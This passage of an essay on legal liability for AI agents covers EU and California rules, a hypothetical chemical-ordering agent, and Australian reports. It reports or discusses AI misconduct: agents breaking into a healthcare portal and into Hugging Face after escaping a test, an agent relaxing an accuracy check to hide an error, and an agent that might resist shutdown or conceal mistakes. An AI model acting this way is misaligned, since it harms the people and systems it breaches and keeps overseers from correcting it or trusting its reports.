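| A defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage |
| A causal link | The product is defective and such defects typically cause this kind of damage |
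| A defect, a causal link or both | Technical complexity or a similar obstacle makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant shows that the point is likely |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Even so, the presumptions could have affected a case like Benavides v. Tesla, in which Judge Bloom declined to treat Autopilot as defective because she was not convinced that Tesla had withheld the collision snapshot deliberately. Article 10 does not mention intent, so a manufacturer that failed to produce a file because of bad indexing might have to prove that its product was not defective.

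The presumption does not cover a company that never kept a log, because a defendant only has to disclose evidence at its disposal. The AI Act closes this gap for high-risk systems by requiring logs, but the minimum retention period is six months, while claimants generally have three years to sue. A company may therefore have lawfully deleted the log by the time an injured person sues.

### The wrong drum of floor cleaner

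In a hypothetical case, a warehouse uses an AI agent from a software company to reorder supplies. The manager lets the agent place any order worth less than 500 (in dollars or euros) without approval. One day the usual floor-cleaning product, which contains bleach, is out of stock, and the agent orders an acid costing 180 as a substitute. A self-employed cleaner pours it into a tank that still holds some of the old product, breathes in the resulting chlorine gas, and spends a week in hospital. The new drum had a correct warning label, but the cleaner had not read it.

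If this happens in California, the cleaner can sue both the warehouse and the software company for negligence. The cleaner might argue that a careful warehouse manager would not have let software choose substitutes for dangerous chemicals, and that the software company should have tested for such mistakes or blocked them. AB 316 prevents both from defending themselves by saying that the agent made the choice. But the warehouse could still argue that it had no reason to expect a problem, because the agent had already placed 4,000 orders without one.

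The log could settle that argument. If it shows that the manager had corrected three bad substitutions in the previous month, the accident was easy to foresee. The cleaner can demand the log through discovery, in which each side in an American lawsuit obtains evidence from the other, but AB 316 does not require anyone to keep a log. Baker Botts expects companies to need better records now that their defence depends on showing reasonable care. Careful companies therefore have more reason to keep logs than companies that suspect their logs would look bad.

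In the EU, the cleaner's best claim would be against the software company under the new Directive, provided the agent was new enough:

| Question | California, negligence claim | EU, claim against the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Was the cleaner hurt? | Cleaner proves it | Cleaner proves it |
| Was the defendant careless? | Cleaner proves it | Irrelevant |
| Was the agent defective? | Not required, but may help to show carelessness | Cleaner proves it, unless a presumption applies |
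| Did that cause the injury? | Cleaner proves it | Cleaner proves it, unless a presumption applies |
| Did the agent act autonomously? | No defence | No defence in itself, since the claim does not depend on fault |
| Did the warehouse share the blame? | Software company can argue this to reduce its share | Does not reduce what the software company owes the cleaner |
| Should the cleaner have read the label? | Defendant proves it, to reduce the damages | Defendant proves it, to reduce the damages |

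Suppose the losses come to 100,000, and the court assigns 50% of the fault to the software company, 30% to the warehouse and 20% to the cleaner. The cleaner is entitled to 80,000 under either system. In the EU, the software company can owe the full 80,000 and would have to recover the warehouse's part itself. In California, each defendant owes only its own share of any compensation for pain and suffering, so the cleaner would lose some of the money if the warehouse went bankrupt.

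A claim against the warehouse would be harder in the EU. The Directive does not normally cover a business that only uses a product, so the cleaner would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with disclosure rules and presumptions for such claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

The AI Act would probably not help either, because ordering floor cleaner is not on its list of high-risk purposes. The same agent could be high-risk if it also assigned tasks to warehouse staff based on their behaviour. This boundary makes sense for protecting people's rights, but it is a poor guide to which agents will need a record after an accident. The Australian adviser Neely (2026) suggests a more practical boundary in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*. A chat log is enough for an agent that summarises documents or books meetings,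 but a company needs proper records once an agent spends money, commits the business to something or advises a customer. The warehouse's agent would need proper records because it spends money on supplies.

### Australia's recommendation on agents

On 24 November 2026 a committee of Australia's parliament published its final report on AI. Under Recommendation 22, as Neely summarises it, the law must be able to hold people and companies accountable when AI agents carry out tasks for which those people or companies would otherwise be responsible. Like AB 316, the recommendation would not let them shift responsibility to the agent, but it states an aim, whereas AB 316 bars a specific argument. The recommendation alone would not determine how a court should divide the blame between the warehouse and the software company.

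In June an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, and the public did not learn of it until September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. In its early advice in October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. Outsiders would then have evidence that does not depend on a company's willingness to disclose it.

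None of the final report's more than 40 recommendations is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Britain's data protection regulator already takes a similar view of existing law. An official there said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", Neely (2026) reported in *AI agents*. The regulator was making enquiries at the time and had not found any company in breach.

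### Why a machine cannot answer for itself

All these rules assume that people or companies should answer for what an AI system does. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a reason based on what makes delegation to people work. A scientist who relaxes an accuracy check so that a failed simulation will finish may lose the right to run simulations, or even a career, and knowing this gives the scientist a reason not to do it. An AI agent could make the same change, but it has no career to lose and prison cannot deter it. Its developers can repair the system afterwards by retraining the agent or switching it off, but that prospect gives the agent no reason to hold back.

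An agent might correctly predict that relaxing the check will hide an error and still relax it, if success is defined as finishing the simulation. So the prospect of consequences can only influence the people who decide what the agent may do.

Developers can also reduce an agent's real mistakes by penalising it for thousands of simulated ones, but Besanson points out that a finite penalty cannot generally replace a strict limit. An agent that weighs a gain of g against a penalty of p will break the rule whenever g > p. More importantly, training does not replace liability, because somebody has to choose the penalties and pay for the training, and liability gives that person a reason to do so.

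Developers could also try to build an agent that cares about its own future, so that people could threaten it. DeBardeleben considers this possible in principle but dangerous, because the agent might resist being switched off or hide its mistakes to keep its authority.

A third objection is that the argument only restates ordinary law, since nobody tries to punish an autopilot. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but points out that a lawsuit comes after the accident and can't control the agent as it acts. Because companies are liable, they therefore need controls in place beforehand. The software that proposes an action should not be the only software that approves and audits it. In the warehouse, a separate check might have compared the substitute's safety data with the usual cleaner's.

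DeBardeleben applies the argument to an incident in July 2026, when an agent escaped from a security test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, which no person had directed individually. But OpenAI had told the agent to look for advanced ways to break into systems, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. Calling the agent "rogue" would draw attention away from those decisions. A record of the agent's actions alone would not have revealed them, so an investigator also needs records of how people set up the test.

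### Responsibility without control

The argument from consequences shows that some person or company should answer, but not which one. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. AB 316 could add to this problem because, as Baker Botts notes, a deployer cannot argue that the AI acted by itself, even if the deployer had little insight into how the model worked.

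This looks unfair to the warehouse if, as Matthias assumes, people are responsible only for what they control. Its manager could not inspect the language model, had no say in how the software company trained it and probably accepted a standard contract. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an individual operator, but a small business can end up in much the same position.

But the warehouse did control the delegation. The manager chose to use an agent, set the limit at 500 and could have excluded chemicals. California also requires the cleaner to prove that the warehouse was careless, so the manager would not have to pay merely for using AI. The complaint of unfairness would be stronger if the software company had assured its customers that the agent would never substitute one chemical for another.

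Strict liability under the EU's Directive does not depend on control in the same way, but it falls mainly on manufacturers, which can test their products, insure themselves and include the cost in their prices. They also cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the people they injure. If a careful manufacturer did not have to pay, the loss would fall on the cleaner, who had no control over the agent. Making a careful manufacturer pay seems fair to me only as a way of distributing losses, and it does not imply that the company's engineers were careless.

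Punishment needs a stronger justification because it expresses blame. In November 2026 Australia's government was considering making it a crime for an AI company not to take reasonable steps against harmful behaviour by its models, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Under this test, a company would be punished for failing to do something it could have done. A court would need records of what the company knew about its model, which safeguards it considered and who decided to release the model.
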